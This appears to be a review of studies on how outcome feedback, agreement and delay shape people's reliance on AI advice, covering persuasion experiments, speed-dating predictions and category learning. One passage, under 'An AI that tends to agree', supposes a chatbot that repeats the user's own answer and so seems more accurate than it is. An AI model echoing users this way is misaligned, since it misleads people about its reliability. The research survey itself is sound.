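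They also made the final test harder for the model. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Anyone who switched to that answer was therefore overrelying on the AI.

| Form of advice | Model's record | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
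| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The main result held up. In conversations, a good record made the model far more persuasive than a bad one when participants saw the correct answers. Without feedback, the always-wrong model was slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but they also worked better when the model had a good record. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that the record mattered more in conversations than with hints. Participants may have learned whether the AI's answer was a good cue without building rapport with it.

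The same table shows that feedback can increase overreliance. Among participants whose model had been right four times, 38% accepted its wrong answer without feedback and 67% with feedback. Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback changed the effect of the model's record, but did not test this difference on its own. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the 29-point gap is about 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the always-wrong model, feedback reduced overreliance by a similar amount, from 48% to 21%. Averaged over the two records, overreliance was about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

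Switching in the fifth conversation was a sensible choice for participants with the always-right model, given their experience, although it turned out badly. In the first four conversations, the model had disagreed with them only on the two questions they got wrong, so the feedback showed them losing both disagreements. Their own confidence was also a poor guide. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

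The experiment also shows only the downside of relying on an AI with a good record, because the final advice was always wrong and participants couldn't gain from following it. An AI that deserves its good record is rarely wrong, so users will usually benefit from following it more. The danger is greatest when a system does well on ordinary cases and then is given one it handles badly, because its good record makes users less likely to catch the error.

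### Language models and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether a good record helps human advisors as much as it helps a language model. They kept data from 386 adults recruited online. The advisors were either some of these participants or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Advisors had been right in all or half of the first four conversations, and they were right half the time in the fifth. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, so this experiment measures the effect of an advisor's record, not the effect of feedback.

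| Advisor | Persuasion after an always-right record | After a half-right record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The record made a large difference for the language model and no clear difference for the humans. One explanation is that the human advisors often gave poor arguments for correct answers. Like the model, they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and on 48% of trials they had chosen a different answer themselves. When they argued for a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. Participants estimated that the always-right humans and the always-right model had made errors about equally often, but credited only the model for this when rating reliability. So people can learn from outcomes that an advisor has been right and still be reluctant to rely on it if its reasons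 seem weak.

The language model also persuaded more participants from the start. In the first conversation, it changed the minds of 83% of those it disagreed with, compared with 50% for human advisors. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls after bad outcomes rather than building up through good ones. This fits the first two experiments, in which persuasion without feedback was already close to 90% and had little room to rise.

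It fits the third experiment less well. Participants felt sure of their answers, and without feedback only 38% gave way to the always-right model. Seeing the model's good record raised that figure by 29 points. In the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of participants in the first conversation and 90% in the fifth after an always-right record, though this rise could be due to chance. But the 83% combines the always-right and half-right groups, so by design about three-quarters of the claims behind it were true, compared with half of the final claims. When Jones and colleagues instead compared conversations in which true and false advice were equally common, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%, but this comparison was exploratory and only just statistically significant. These results suggest that good outcomes build reliance when people start out doubtful.

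### Predicting second dates

When an AI is usually better than its users, feedback needs to increase their reliance on it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, using two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including how each person had rated the other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. They then estimated each couple's chance of a second date, from 0% to 100%.

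Participants first made predictions about 12 couples on their own. They then went through the same couples again, saw the predictions of a machine-learning model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some participants then learned what had happened with each couple before moving on to the next. Some also saw explanations of which facts the model relied on, either in general or for that couple. The first two couples were for practice.

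Feedback raised the weight participants gave to advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects that depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance. It reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the reduction was about 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

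Feedback also made people's use of the advice more extreme:

| Use of the advice | Weight of advice | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the AI's estimate | Below 0 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Stayed put, or moved as far as the AI's estimate or less | 0 to 1 | 88.3% | 72.1% |
| Moved past the AI's estimate | Above 1 | 8.5% | 21.3% |

Suppose someone first gives a couple a 50% chance and the AI estimates 70%. A final answer of 90% overshoots the advice, with a weight of 2, while 40% moves away from it, with a weight of −0.5. Ahn and colleagues argue that both reactions harm accuracy and so help explain why greater trust brought so little improvement.

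Their own results, however, suggest that mild overshooting helps. They fitted a curve relating the weight of advice to the improvement in accuracy, and its coefficients put the peak at a weight of about 2. On average, people improved most when they moved about twice the distance from their first estimate to the AI's, and the improvement shrank only when they overshot further.

This probably has much to do with how Ahn and colleagues scored accuracy. They used the absolute error, which is the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, with a second date counted as 1 and no second date as 0. If the true chance of a second date is 70%, someone who answers 70% has an expected absolute error of

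0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Someone who answers 100% has an expected absolute error of only 0.30, because they are exactly right 70% of the time and completely wrong the other 30%. Absolute error therefore rewards exaggeration. The participants' bonus depended on squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. The expected squared error is 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%. Exaggerating can therefore look like an improvement in the analysis while reducing the participant's bonus.

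Outcome feedback may encourage overshooting because the AI gave probabilities, while the outcomes were always yes or no. A participant who sees the AI predict 70% and then learns that the couple did want a second date might conclude that the AI was too cautious, and round the AI's next estimate up. Ahn and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that feedback produced more very small errors and more very large ones, because a prediction near 0% or 100% is usually either almost right or badly wrong.

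### After the AI's advice has hurt the user

Moving away from the advice is harder to justify, because the AI's estimates were better than the participants' on average. To see when participants did this, Ahn and colleagues looked at how they responded to the next case after the AI had misled them. The AI had misled a participant if the participant's first estimate was closer to the outcome than the AI's, but the participant then moved toward the AI's estimate and became less accurate.

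After the AI's advice had hurt them, participants who saw outcomes gave it less weight on the next couple, and their errors on that couple increased. Participants without feedback showed no such drop in weight, as we would expect, since they couldn't know that the advice had hurt them. Ahn and colleagues relate these results to research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

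One bad prediction is some evidence against the AI, but the couples came in random order, so the error gave no special reason to distrust the prediction about the next couple.

The evidence that these reactions reduced accuracy is less clear than the evidence that they reduced reliance. In the analysis of errors on the next couple, the estimated effect of having been misled was 0.38 with feedback and 0.11 without it, though the second estimate was just short of statistical significance. Participants without feedback never saw the outcome, so they couldn't have been reacting to it. Some of the link between being misled and doing badly on the next couple may therefore have another cause, such as differences in skill between participants. The analysis was also exploratory and combined the data from both experiments.

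### Why large changes in reliance bring small gains in accuracy

Ahn and colleagues call the gap between increased trust and improved accuracy a paradox. Much of the gap follows from arithmetic, even for users who never overshoot or overreact. In the earlier example, Ada followed the AI in 15 of 30 disagreements and Ben followed it in 24. Neither could tell good advice from bad. Six of the nine extra recommendations Ben followed were right and three were wrong, so he made only three more correct decisions than Ada in 100 cases.

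The gain is limited partly because following more advice makes no difference when the user and the AI already agree, which happens in 70 of the 100 cases in the example. In the other 30, each wrong recommendation that a user newly accepts cancels out a right one. If the AI is right in two out of three disagreements, a user must follow three more recommendations to gain one correct decision. If it is right in 55% of them, the user must follow ten more. An experiment can therefore show a clear rise in reliance but be too small to detect the resulting improvement in accuracy.

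Estimates on a scale raise a similar problem, because moving toward the AI's estimate helps on some cases and hurts on others.

### Feedback and confidence in oneself

Outcome feedback also shows users their own errors, so it could help them judge when to prefer their own answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea by randomly giving or withholding feedback while 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year.

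Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the confidence it displayed averaged about 80%. Depending on the group, the AI gave advice, the AI made the decision itself, or the computer chose between the person's answer and the AI's by taking the one with higher confidence.

While working with the AI, participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's confidence. Participants working alone were right only 64% of the time, and most were already overconfident, so for most of them this shift widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Without feedback, the shift persisted after they stopped working with the AI. With feedback, it was smaller, and by the last 40 predictions participants' confidence was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than at the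 start. Li and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing how often they were wrong. However, the overall effect of feedback was small.

Helping people judge their own accuracy could help them use advice better. In the group that received advice, participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to reject more correct recommendations and to finish with lower accuracy. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations, as we would expect from overconfident people. But these are correlations, and Li and colleagues examined how feedback affected confidence, not whether it reduced overreliance or underreliance.

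Feedback didn't noticeably improve participants' skill at making predictions either. Their own accuracy stayed about the same from the first 40 predictions to the last, so any benefit would have had to come from knowing their limits better.

### The overall level of reliance and the single case

Feedback had different effects in the experiments by Jones and by Ahn. It protected people from a bad AI in the conversations, and it led them to rely on the AI more in the dating predictions. Both results make sense if feedback moves people's general reliance on an AI toward the level its record justifies. The dating model usually did better than its users, so reliance rose. The language model's record was good for some participants and bad for others, so reliance rose in the first group and fell in the second.

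Feedback can improve how much people rely on advice overall without helping them tell whether a particular recommendation is right. In the first conversation experiment, participants who had received feedback switched to the model's final answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the final conversation and 47% after it. They could not tell true answers from false ones on those questions, and participants without feedback did no better.

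Knowing something about the question did help. Jones and colleagues combined the first and final conversations from all four experiments, where the model's record didn't indicate whether its current claim was true. When participants had been 50% confident in their first answer, the language model was about equally persuasive for true and false claims. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when its claim was true, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer. One-line hints showed no such difference in the third experiment, which suggests that participants needed an argument to examine.

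A shift in the general level of reliance doesn't explain everything Ahn and colleagues found. If feedback had only made everyone rely on the AI a little more, a smaller share of people would have moved away from its advice, but that share doubled. Case-by-case feedback seems to have gradually raised reliance, because the AI was usually better, while also causing sharp drops after particular disappointments.

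Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, looked more closely at how people apply what they know about an adviser in general to single cases. Across two experiments, 89 people judged the direction in which dots were moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers in turn. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. Others differed in how confident they were, or in how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. Participants saw the correct direction after each of the 54 cases they completed with an adviser.

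Zonca and colleagues calculated the best possible final answer for every case from the participant's and the adviser's judgments, their confidence and what was known about their abilities. Participants adapted to the different advisers, which generally improved their accuracy. But they gave too much weight to their own judgments and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to individual cases. For example, if an adviser's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, its advice deserves much more weight when its confidence is high than when it is low. The researchers call the failure to make such adjustments a "global-to-local deficit".

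Participants in the second experiment were told outright how accurate and how confident they and each adviser were, and how well each party's confidence tracked its accuracy. They still made the same errors, so a failure to learn these facts from feedback can't fully explain the errors. Because every participant received feedback, the experiments can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

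People can learn to use an AI's confidence case by case in a simpler setting. Participants did so in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment, where they had no first judgment of their own to defend. Zonca's participants had to weigh two judgments and two confidence ratings against each other, which is closer to what a doctor or a judge does when they disagree with a recommendation.

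## What people infer when no outcomes are shown

Many users never find out whether the AI was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where it takes years to see how the admitted students do and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have done. Users still judge the AI, mostly by how often it agrees with them. When they feel sure of an answer, the AI seems competent if it agrees and mistaken if it doesn't.

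### How agreement depends on accuracy

On a yes-or-no question, the user and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

| AI's accuracy | Agreement if the user is right 50% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
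| 60% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 75% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% | 82% |

A more accurate AI agrees more often with any user who does better than chance. If the user is only guessing, agreement is always 50%, however accurate the AI is.

Even for a user who is right 70% of the time, agreement with an AI is a weak signal of the AI's accuracy. An AI that is 90% accurate agrees with this user only 12 percentage points more often than one that is 60% accurate. If the user saw outcomes, they would see a 30-point difference. The user would need about nine times as many cases to tell the two AIs apart as reliably from agreement alone.

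Agreement also makes a good AI look worse than it is. As Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out, people who treat the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy will underestimate it unless they are always right themselves. The user in the example would put the 90% AI at 66% and the 60% AI at 54%, so the better AI loses 24 points and the worse one only 6. Users who know their own accuracy can correct for this:

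AI's accuracy = (agreement − (1 − h)) ÷ (2h − 1)

With 66% agreement and h = 0.7, this gives 0.36 ÷ 0.4, or 90%.

### Confidence as a substitute for outcomes

Users can learn more from agreement if they consider how sure they were of their own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do this, and call it the "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer should think the AI has a 90% chance of being right if it agrees and a 10% chance if it disagrees. The error-driven learning rule can use that probability in place of the missing outcome.

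Suppose the user's 70% accuracy comes from being right on 90% of the cases they feel sure about and 50% of the rest, in equal numbers. On the sure cases, the 90% AI agrees with the user 82% of the time and the 60% AI 58%, a gap of 24 points. On the rest, the two AIs agree with the user equally often. Ignoring those cases doubles the gap, so the user needs about four times as many cases as someone who sees outcomes, rather than nine times as many.

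Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn this way. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard advice from one of four virtual advisors, and answered again. The advisors had faces and voices, so participants may have thought of them more as people than as machines. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants' first answers were right about 71% of the time. In *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter on a similar task, Jaquiery calculates that advisors with these accuracy rates agree with a participant 62.6% and 54.2% of the time, respectively.

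In a study by Pescetelli and Yeung, half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. After about 100 encounters with each advisor, both groups had let the accurate advisors influence them more. Participants without feedback also tended to rate these advisors as more competent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the two groups, though with 23 people in each, they could have missed a moderate one.

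Another of their experiments tested the role of confidence more directly. Three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. When participants' answers were correct, one advisor agreed more if they were sure, another agreed more if they were unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on their confidence. Without feedback, participants gave their highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more when they were sure, as the heuristic predicts. With feedback, they rated that advisor lowest and preferred the one who agreed more when they were unsure, whose advice was more informative. However, the heuristic doesn't fully explain the ratings without feedback. It predicts the lowest ratings for the advisor who agreed more when participants were unsure, but participants gave them to the advisor whose agreement didn't depend on confidence.

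### Shared errors

The formula assumes that the user and the AI make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on wrong answers, and the user will count those agreements as evidence that the AI is accurate.

Pescetelli and Yeung created this problem on purpose in an experiment with another 46 people. They varied each advisor's accuracy and agreement rate separately by making its advice depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. Over 100 cases, a participant who was right on 70 could expect the following:

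| Advisor | Cases where it agrees | Participant's mistakes it objects to (of 30) | Participant's right answers it objects to (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees often | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| 80% accurate, agrees less | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| 60% accurate, agrees often | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| 60% accurate, agrees less | 60 | 15 | 25 |

Without feedback, participants rated advisors that often agreed with them as more competent, regardless of accuracy. In effect, they preferred an advisor that objected to 5 of their 30 mistakes over one that objected to 25. The preferred advisor was also right in only 5 of the 20 cases where it disagreed with them, so following it in those cases would have made their decisions worse. Accuracy had a small effect on how far participants moved toward the advice, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, although participants still somewhat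 favored advisors that agreed with them.

Lu and Yin found the same preference for agreement when the advice came from a machine-learning model. They asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants answered before and after seeing a model's prediction, and never learned the result. The first 20 cases were ones where people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed on an answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in 6.

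Lu and Yin built three models, each right in 14 of the 20 cases. The first always gave the answer most people gave, so it was wrong in the same six cases as they were. The second gave the majority answer in only eight cases. It avoided all six of the majority's mistakes but made six others. The third fell in between. In practice, the three models agreed with participants' first answers 90%, 45% and 67% of the time, respectively.

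In the next ten cases, all three models made identical predictions. When participants disagreed with their model, those whose model had agreed with them most in the earlier cases were more likely to switch to its answer than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, although its accuracy was the same. Their final answers matched the model's more often even when it was wrong, so the earlier agreement had made them more likely to follow it in general without helping them see which advice was good.

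Those ten cases were also ones that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. Participants had formed their opinion of the model on cases where they felt little need for help, then applied it to cases where they needed more, even though an AI can be good at one kind of case and poor at the other.

### Overconfident users

People who overrate themselves will underrate an AI that is better than they are. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 90%. They notice that an AI that is right 90% of the time agrees with them in 66% of cases. Using the correction formula with h = 0.9, they would calculate the AI's accuracy as 0.56 ÷ 0.8, or 70%, and so get the two accuracies backwards.

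People may discount advice even without such a calculation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which the researchers attributed to people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. Advisors also gained reputations quickly and lost good ones more easily than they earned them. If users count each confident disagreement as a failure, an AI could lose its good reputation by often being right where they are wrong.

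Telling people the AI's accuracy can keep them from basing their reliance on how often it agrees with them. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people worked with a model that gave the majority answer in either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and was right in either 50% or 80% of them. They then saw its overall accuracy for those cases, but no individual results. Afterward, they relied more on the more accurate models, and agreement no longer clearly affected their reliance.

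If anything, participants with an 80% accurate model relied on it slightly more when it had often disagreed with them, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants had begun to doubt themselves. The agreement formula could explain why, because it also gives an estimate of the user's accuracy once the AI's is known. Someone who agrees half the time with an AI that is right 80% of the time would conclude that they are no better than chance, and someone who agrees 80% of the time would conclude that they are always right. Both conclusions would have been wrong here, because the errors weren't independent and the majority answer was right in 70% of cases in both groups.

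In a third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, Lu and Yin varied how sure people were likely to feel when the model agreed with them and when it disagreed. Confident disagreements reduced reliance if participants had mostly been confident when the model agreed, but made no difference if they had mostly been unsure, a pattern that a simple weighting rule would not predict. People who feel unsure about a task may therefore ignore a warning sign when the AI contradicts something they do know. This result is less secure than the others because Lu and Yin analyzed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model in at most 8 of 12 cases. They did this because the groups turned out to differ in how often the model agreed with them, but dropping people on that basis can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

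### An AI that tends to agree

An AI can also agree with a user often because it copies the user's answer, as a chatbot might after the user has stated an opinion. Suppose an AI repeats the user's answer in 30% of cases and otherwise makes its own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. If the user is right 70% of the time, the AI will agree with them in about 68% of cases. This is slightly more often than an independent AI with 90% accuracy would agree, even though the copying AI is right only 63% of the time.

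The difference between the two AIs matters most when they disagree with the user. The independent 90% AI is right in 79% of its disagreements with this user, while the one that repeats answers is right in only 39%. A user who judged both by agreement would trust them about equally, but would be right to follow only the independent one in a disagreement.

### When agreement is a useful guide

Users can learn something about an AI's accuracy from whether it agrees with them if they are clearly better than chance, have a realistic idea of their own accuracy, and make different mistakes from the AI. They also need to reach their own answer before they see the advice. If the AI's answer comes first and shapes theirs, they will agree more often however accurate it is.

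Agreement is more informative when questions have more than two possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly among them, a user who is right 70% of the time would agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in 64% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time in 46%. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 12 when there are only two options. Numerical estimates may also help, since users can see how far the AI's estimate is from their own. Jones and colleagues cite Yaniv and Kleinberger among studies in which people adapted to an advisor's quality without feedback, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much less accurate than their own.

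### Repeated use without feedback

Long experience with an AI doesn't necessarily help users who see no outcomes. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 people judged the ages of 160 faces. For each face, they stated how likely the person was to be over 21, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. Their first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time and their revised ones 66%, while the AI was right 76% of the time. Even after revising, 91% of participants did worse than the AI, so most would have gained by following it more. But neither their accuracy nor their use of advice showed a clear change over the 160 rounds.

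Participants responded to the recommendation they were shown. When they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI's recommendation was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. The agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts that such a disagreement should also reduce trust in later advice, especially if the participant had dismissed the recommendation. Participants adjusted their estimates slightly less on the next face, but the effect was close to zero after controlling for other factors.

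People learned so little partly because agreement with the AI was a weak cue to its accuracy. If errors are independent, a user who is right 62% of the time would agree with this AI on about 90 of the 160 faces and with a 60% accurate AI on about 84. Chance alone typically shifts such a count by about six, which is as large as the difference between the two. Lu and Yin's participants had a much stronger cue, because agreement on cases that people felt sure about ranged from 45% to 90% across the models they saw. Participants in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied had no such cue, because the model agreed with them equally often whatever its record.

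Participants in the age experiment also ended with only a rough idea of how good the AI was. The researchers had told half of them at the start that it was right about 76% of the time. At the end, this group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and those who had received no figure estimated it at 67%. Individual guesses were further off, by an average of 14 points in the informed group and 18 in the other. All participants worked with the same AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed a much worse one.

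## Delayed and noisy outcomes

Many users learn how their cases turned out only weeks or months later, and the result often depends on luck as well as on the advice. Suppose a loan officer decides 20 applications a week with help from an AI, and a typical default comes to light about six months after the loan. The officer will make about 500 more decisions before learning the result of the first one.

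To learn from that default, the officer has to remember the application, the AI's recommendation and their own first judgment from six months earlier. People who know a result tend to believe they expected it all along (hindsight bias), so the officer's memory of that first judgment may be wrong. The borrower may also have lost a job since then, in which case the default is weak evidence that the loan was a mistake.

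A bank can prevent some of this by recording every recommendation and every first judgment. Anyone can then count how often the AI was right, though the count will be six months out of date. It is harder for the officer to learn which applications the AI misjudges, because that requires connecting each result with the details of its case.

### Delays in learning to sort pictures

Psychologists have studied delayed feedback mostly with category learning, in which people sort pictures into two groups by trial and error. In some tasks, one feature is enough (for example, small rectangles go in one group and large ones in the other). In others, people must weigh two features against each other in a way that is hard to put into words.

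*A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reviews experiments in which feedback arrived up to 10 seconds late. The delay didn't affect people learning a simple rule, but when people had to weigh two features, a delay of 2.5 seconds badly impaired learning. During the wait, the researchers had shown a pattern similar to the picture being judged, to stop people from holding that picture in mind. When the pattern looked different from the picture, the loss of accuracy fell from about 20 percentage points to 10. Valentin and colleagues argue that people can keep a rule in memory until feedback arrives, whereas learning to blend features depends on brain connections that feedback can strengthen only while the trace of the picture is still active.

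A single intervening case can have a similar effect. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (2026) describes work by J. David Smith and colleagues in which people learned whether an answer was right only after answering the next question. The delay impaired learning of the blended categories but not of the simple rule.

Feedback can also arrive in batches. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), students sorted 600 pictures. Some heard a high tone after each right answer and a low tone after each wrong one. Others heard six tones after every six pictures, high tones first. A student who heard four high tones and two low ones therefore knew their score but not which answers were wrong.

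| What the student had to learn | Pictures | Accuracy with feedback after each picture | After every six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about one feature | Rectangles of dots | 85% | 84% |
| A rule about two features | Rectangles of dots | 75–76% | 72% |
| A rule about two features | Lines | 82% | 74% |
| A blend of two features | Rectangles of dots | 82–84% | 70–71% |

These figures are for the last 100 pictures and leave out students who scored below 60%. More students scored that low when feedback came in batches, so the table probably understates the harm. Batches clearly hurt students learning a two-feature rule about lines, but the drop for the same kind of rule about dots could be due to chance. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that no current theory easily explains the whole pattern.

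"This AI is usually right" resembles a simple rule, and people may be able to learn it from late or pooled results. Learning that an AI misreads a certain combination of color and texture is more like learning a blend. This suggests that delay harms discrimination more than the general level of reliance. The comparison is loose, because after a delay of months people need records or a good memory to learn even a simple rule.

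Delayed feedback isn't always harmful. Smith and Kimball (2010) describe experiments from the 1960s in which delaying feedback after a first test generally improved performance on a later one.

### Delay in business games and with AI advice

In more realistic tasks, people keep making decisions before their earlier ones have taken full effect. The best-known example is the "beer game", a simulated supply chain that John Sterman analyzed in 1989. Players order stock that arrives several rounds later, and many forget what they have already ordered and order it again. Average costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Sterman didn't compare long delays with short ones, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance was caused by the delay.

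Researchers do not appear to have varied the delay before people see outcomes in an experiment on AI advice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten showed participants any outcomes, and none compared participants who saw outcomes with others who didn't. The typical study was one session with about 30 cases, which leaves no time for a realistic delay. Berger and colleagues expect delay and noise to hinder learning, but they base this on research about learning in general.

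### What one noisy result is worth

Good advice can be followed by a bad result. Suppose that for each patient one of two treatments is better, and that the better one works 70% of the time and the other 30%. One AI picks the better treatment for 80% of patients, and a weaker AI does so for 60%. If doctors always follow the advice, the treatment works for 62% of patients with the first AI and 54% with the second. The AIs differ by 20 points in how often their advice is right but by only 8 points in how often the treatment works. A doctor who sees only the results would therefore need seven or eight times as many patients to tell the two AIs apart as one who could see whether each piece of advice was right.

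If a doctor thinks they are equally likely to be using either AI and then sees one treatment fail, they should raise the probability that they are using the weaker AI from 50% to about 55%. If they could see directly that the AI had picked the worse treatment, they should raise it to 67%.

People often react more strongly than this. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about the decision's quality. Yang and colleagues suspected this bias in their picture-recognition experiment. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a patient with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8% of those who have it. Students rated the surgeon's decision to operate as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they knew the odds, which were the same in both cases.

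How a decision is scored can also make the same mistake look mild or severe. In *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991), people earned points for choosing a number close to a hidden target. Missing it by 50 earned 475 points under lenient scoring and lost 750 under harsh scoring. People did best under moderately severe scoring. Very lenient scoring gave them little to learn from, and the researchers argue that very harsh scoring led them to keep changing their approach. If this holds for AI advice, users may be quickest to abandon a good AI where errors have the worst consequences.

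People may handle noise badly partly because they expect to find a rule that always works. *The Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions* (Callahan, 1990) draws this idea from earlier work by Berndt Brehmer. Someone looking for a perfect rule will treat every miss as a reason to try another. In Callahan's experiments, people who saw a statistical forecast before each decision, or the typical size of such forecasts' errors, did better on most measures than people who saw neither.

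### Probability matching

Noise also leads people to switch between options when they would do better to stay with one. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with a user who can't tell which ones. By always following it, the user gets 70% of those cases right. Many people instead divide their choices in proportion to the odds, which psychologists call probability matching. If this user follows the AI 70% of the time, they get only 58% right:

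0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) studied how feedback affects probability matching, the tendency to predict each outcome about as often as it occurs. They paid students to predict the rolls of a ten-sided die with seven sides of one color and three of another. The students knew the odds, so the best strategy was to always predict the more common color.

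In the first experiment, 123 students predicted 50 rolls, and seeing the results made no reliable difference. Students who saw them named the more common color 82% of the time, and the others 80%. In the second, 100 students predicted 300 rolls. Feedback again had no reliable effect over the first 50, but over the last 50, students who saw results named the more common color 87% of the time, and the others 78%. This raised expected accuracy from about 61% to 65%, less than half of the way to the 70% maximum.

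A hint before the first roll worked faster. Some students read descriptions of both strategies and said which would win more money. This raised their use of the better strategy over the first 50 rolls from 77% to 83%, but the difference was no longer reliable by the end. Even students who had picked the better strategy didn't follow it consistently. In the first experiment, they named the rarer color on more than one in ten rolls.

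Financial incentives don't necessarily help. Hogarth and colleagues cite an experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, who gave people a rule that would have made them right 70% of the time. Those with an incentive were more willing to abandon the rule, and they did worse.

With AI advice, switching is a mistake only if the user can't tell good recommendations from bad. A radiologist who overrules an AI on 30% of disagreements may be matching probabilities or may have noticed something in those scans. AI users may need even more cases than Newell's students did, because they also have to learn the odds, which the students knew from the start.

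### Kind and wicked learning environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if people receive prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" if they don't. Wicked feedback can make people more confident in false beliefs. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

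Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the cases people learn from match the cases they later have to judge, apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically. By this definition, noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked, because it averages out as cases accumulate, whereas a systematic difference does not.

| Field | When results arrive | What distorts them |
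|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Usually within days | Mostly chance, since a dry day can follow a sound 70% forecast of rain |
| Radiology | Within weeks after a biopsy, but perhaps years later or never after an all-clear | Doctors investigate suspicious scans far more often than clear ones |
| Hiring | After months or years | Employers never see how rejected applicants would have done |
| Financial advice | Daily for prices, after decades for a pension | Luck, and the disappearance of funds that did badly |

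*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth contrasting weather forecasting, his example of a kind environment, with emergency medicine. Radiology is a kinder environment for learning about false alarms than about missed tumors.

Hogarth and colleagues use hiring to show how a learning environment becomes wicked. A manager who hires only people with high test scores can't learn how low scorers would have performed. If the manager also gives new recruits excellent mentors, their success will make the test look more predictive than it is. The mentoring would have the same effect on the apparent accuracy of an AI that recommends applicants.

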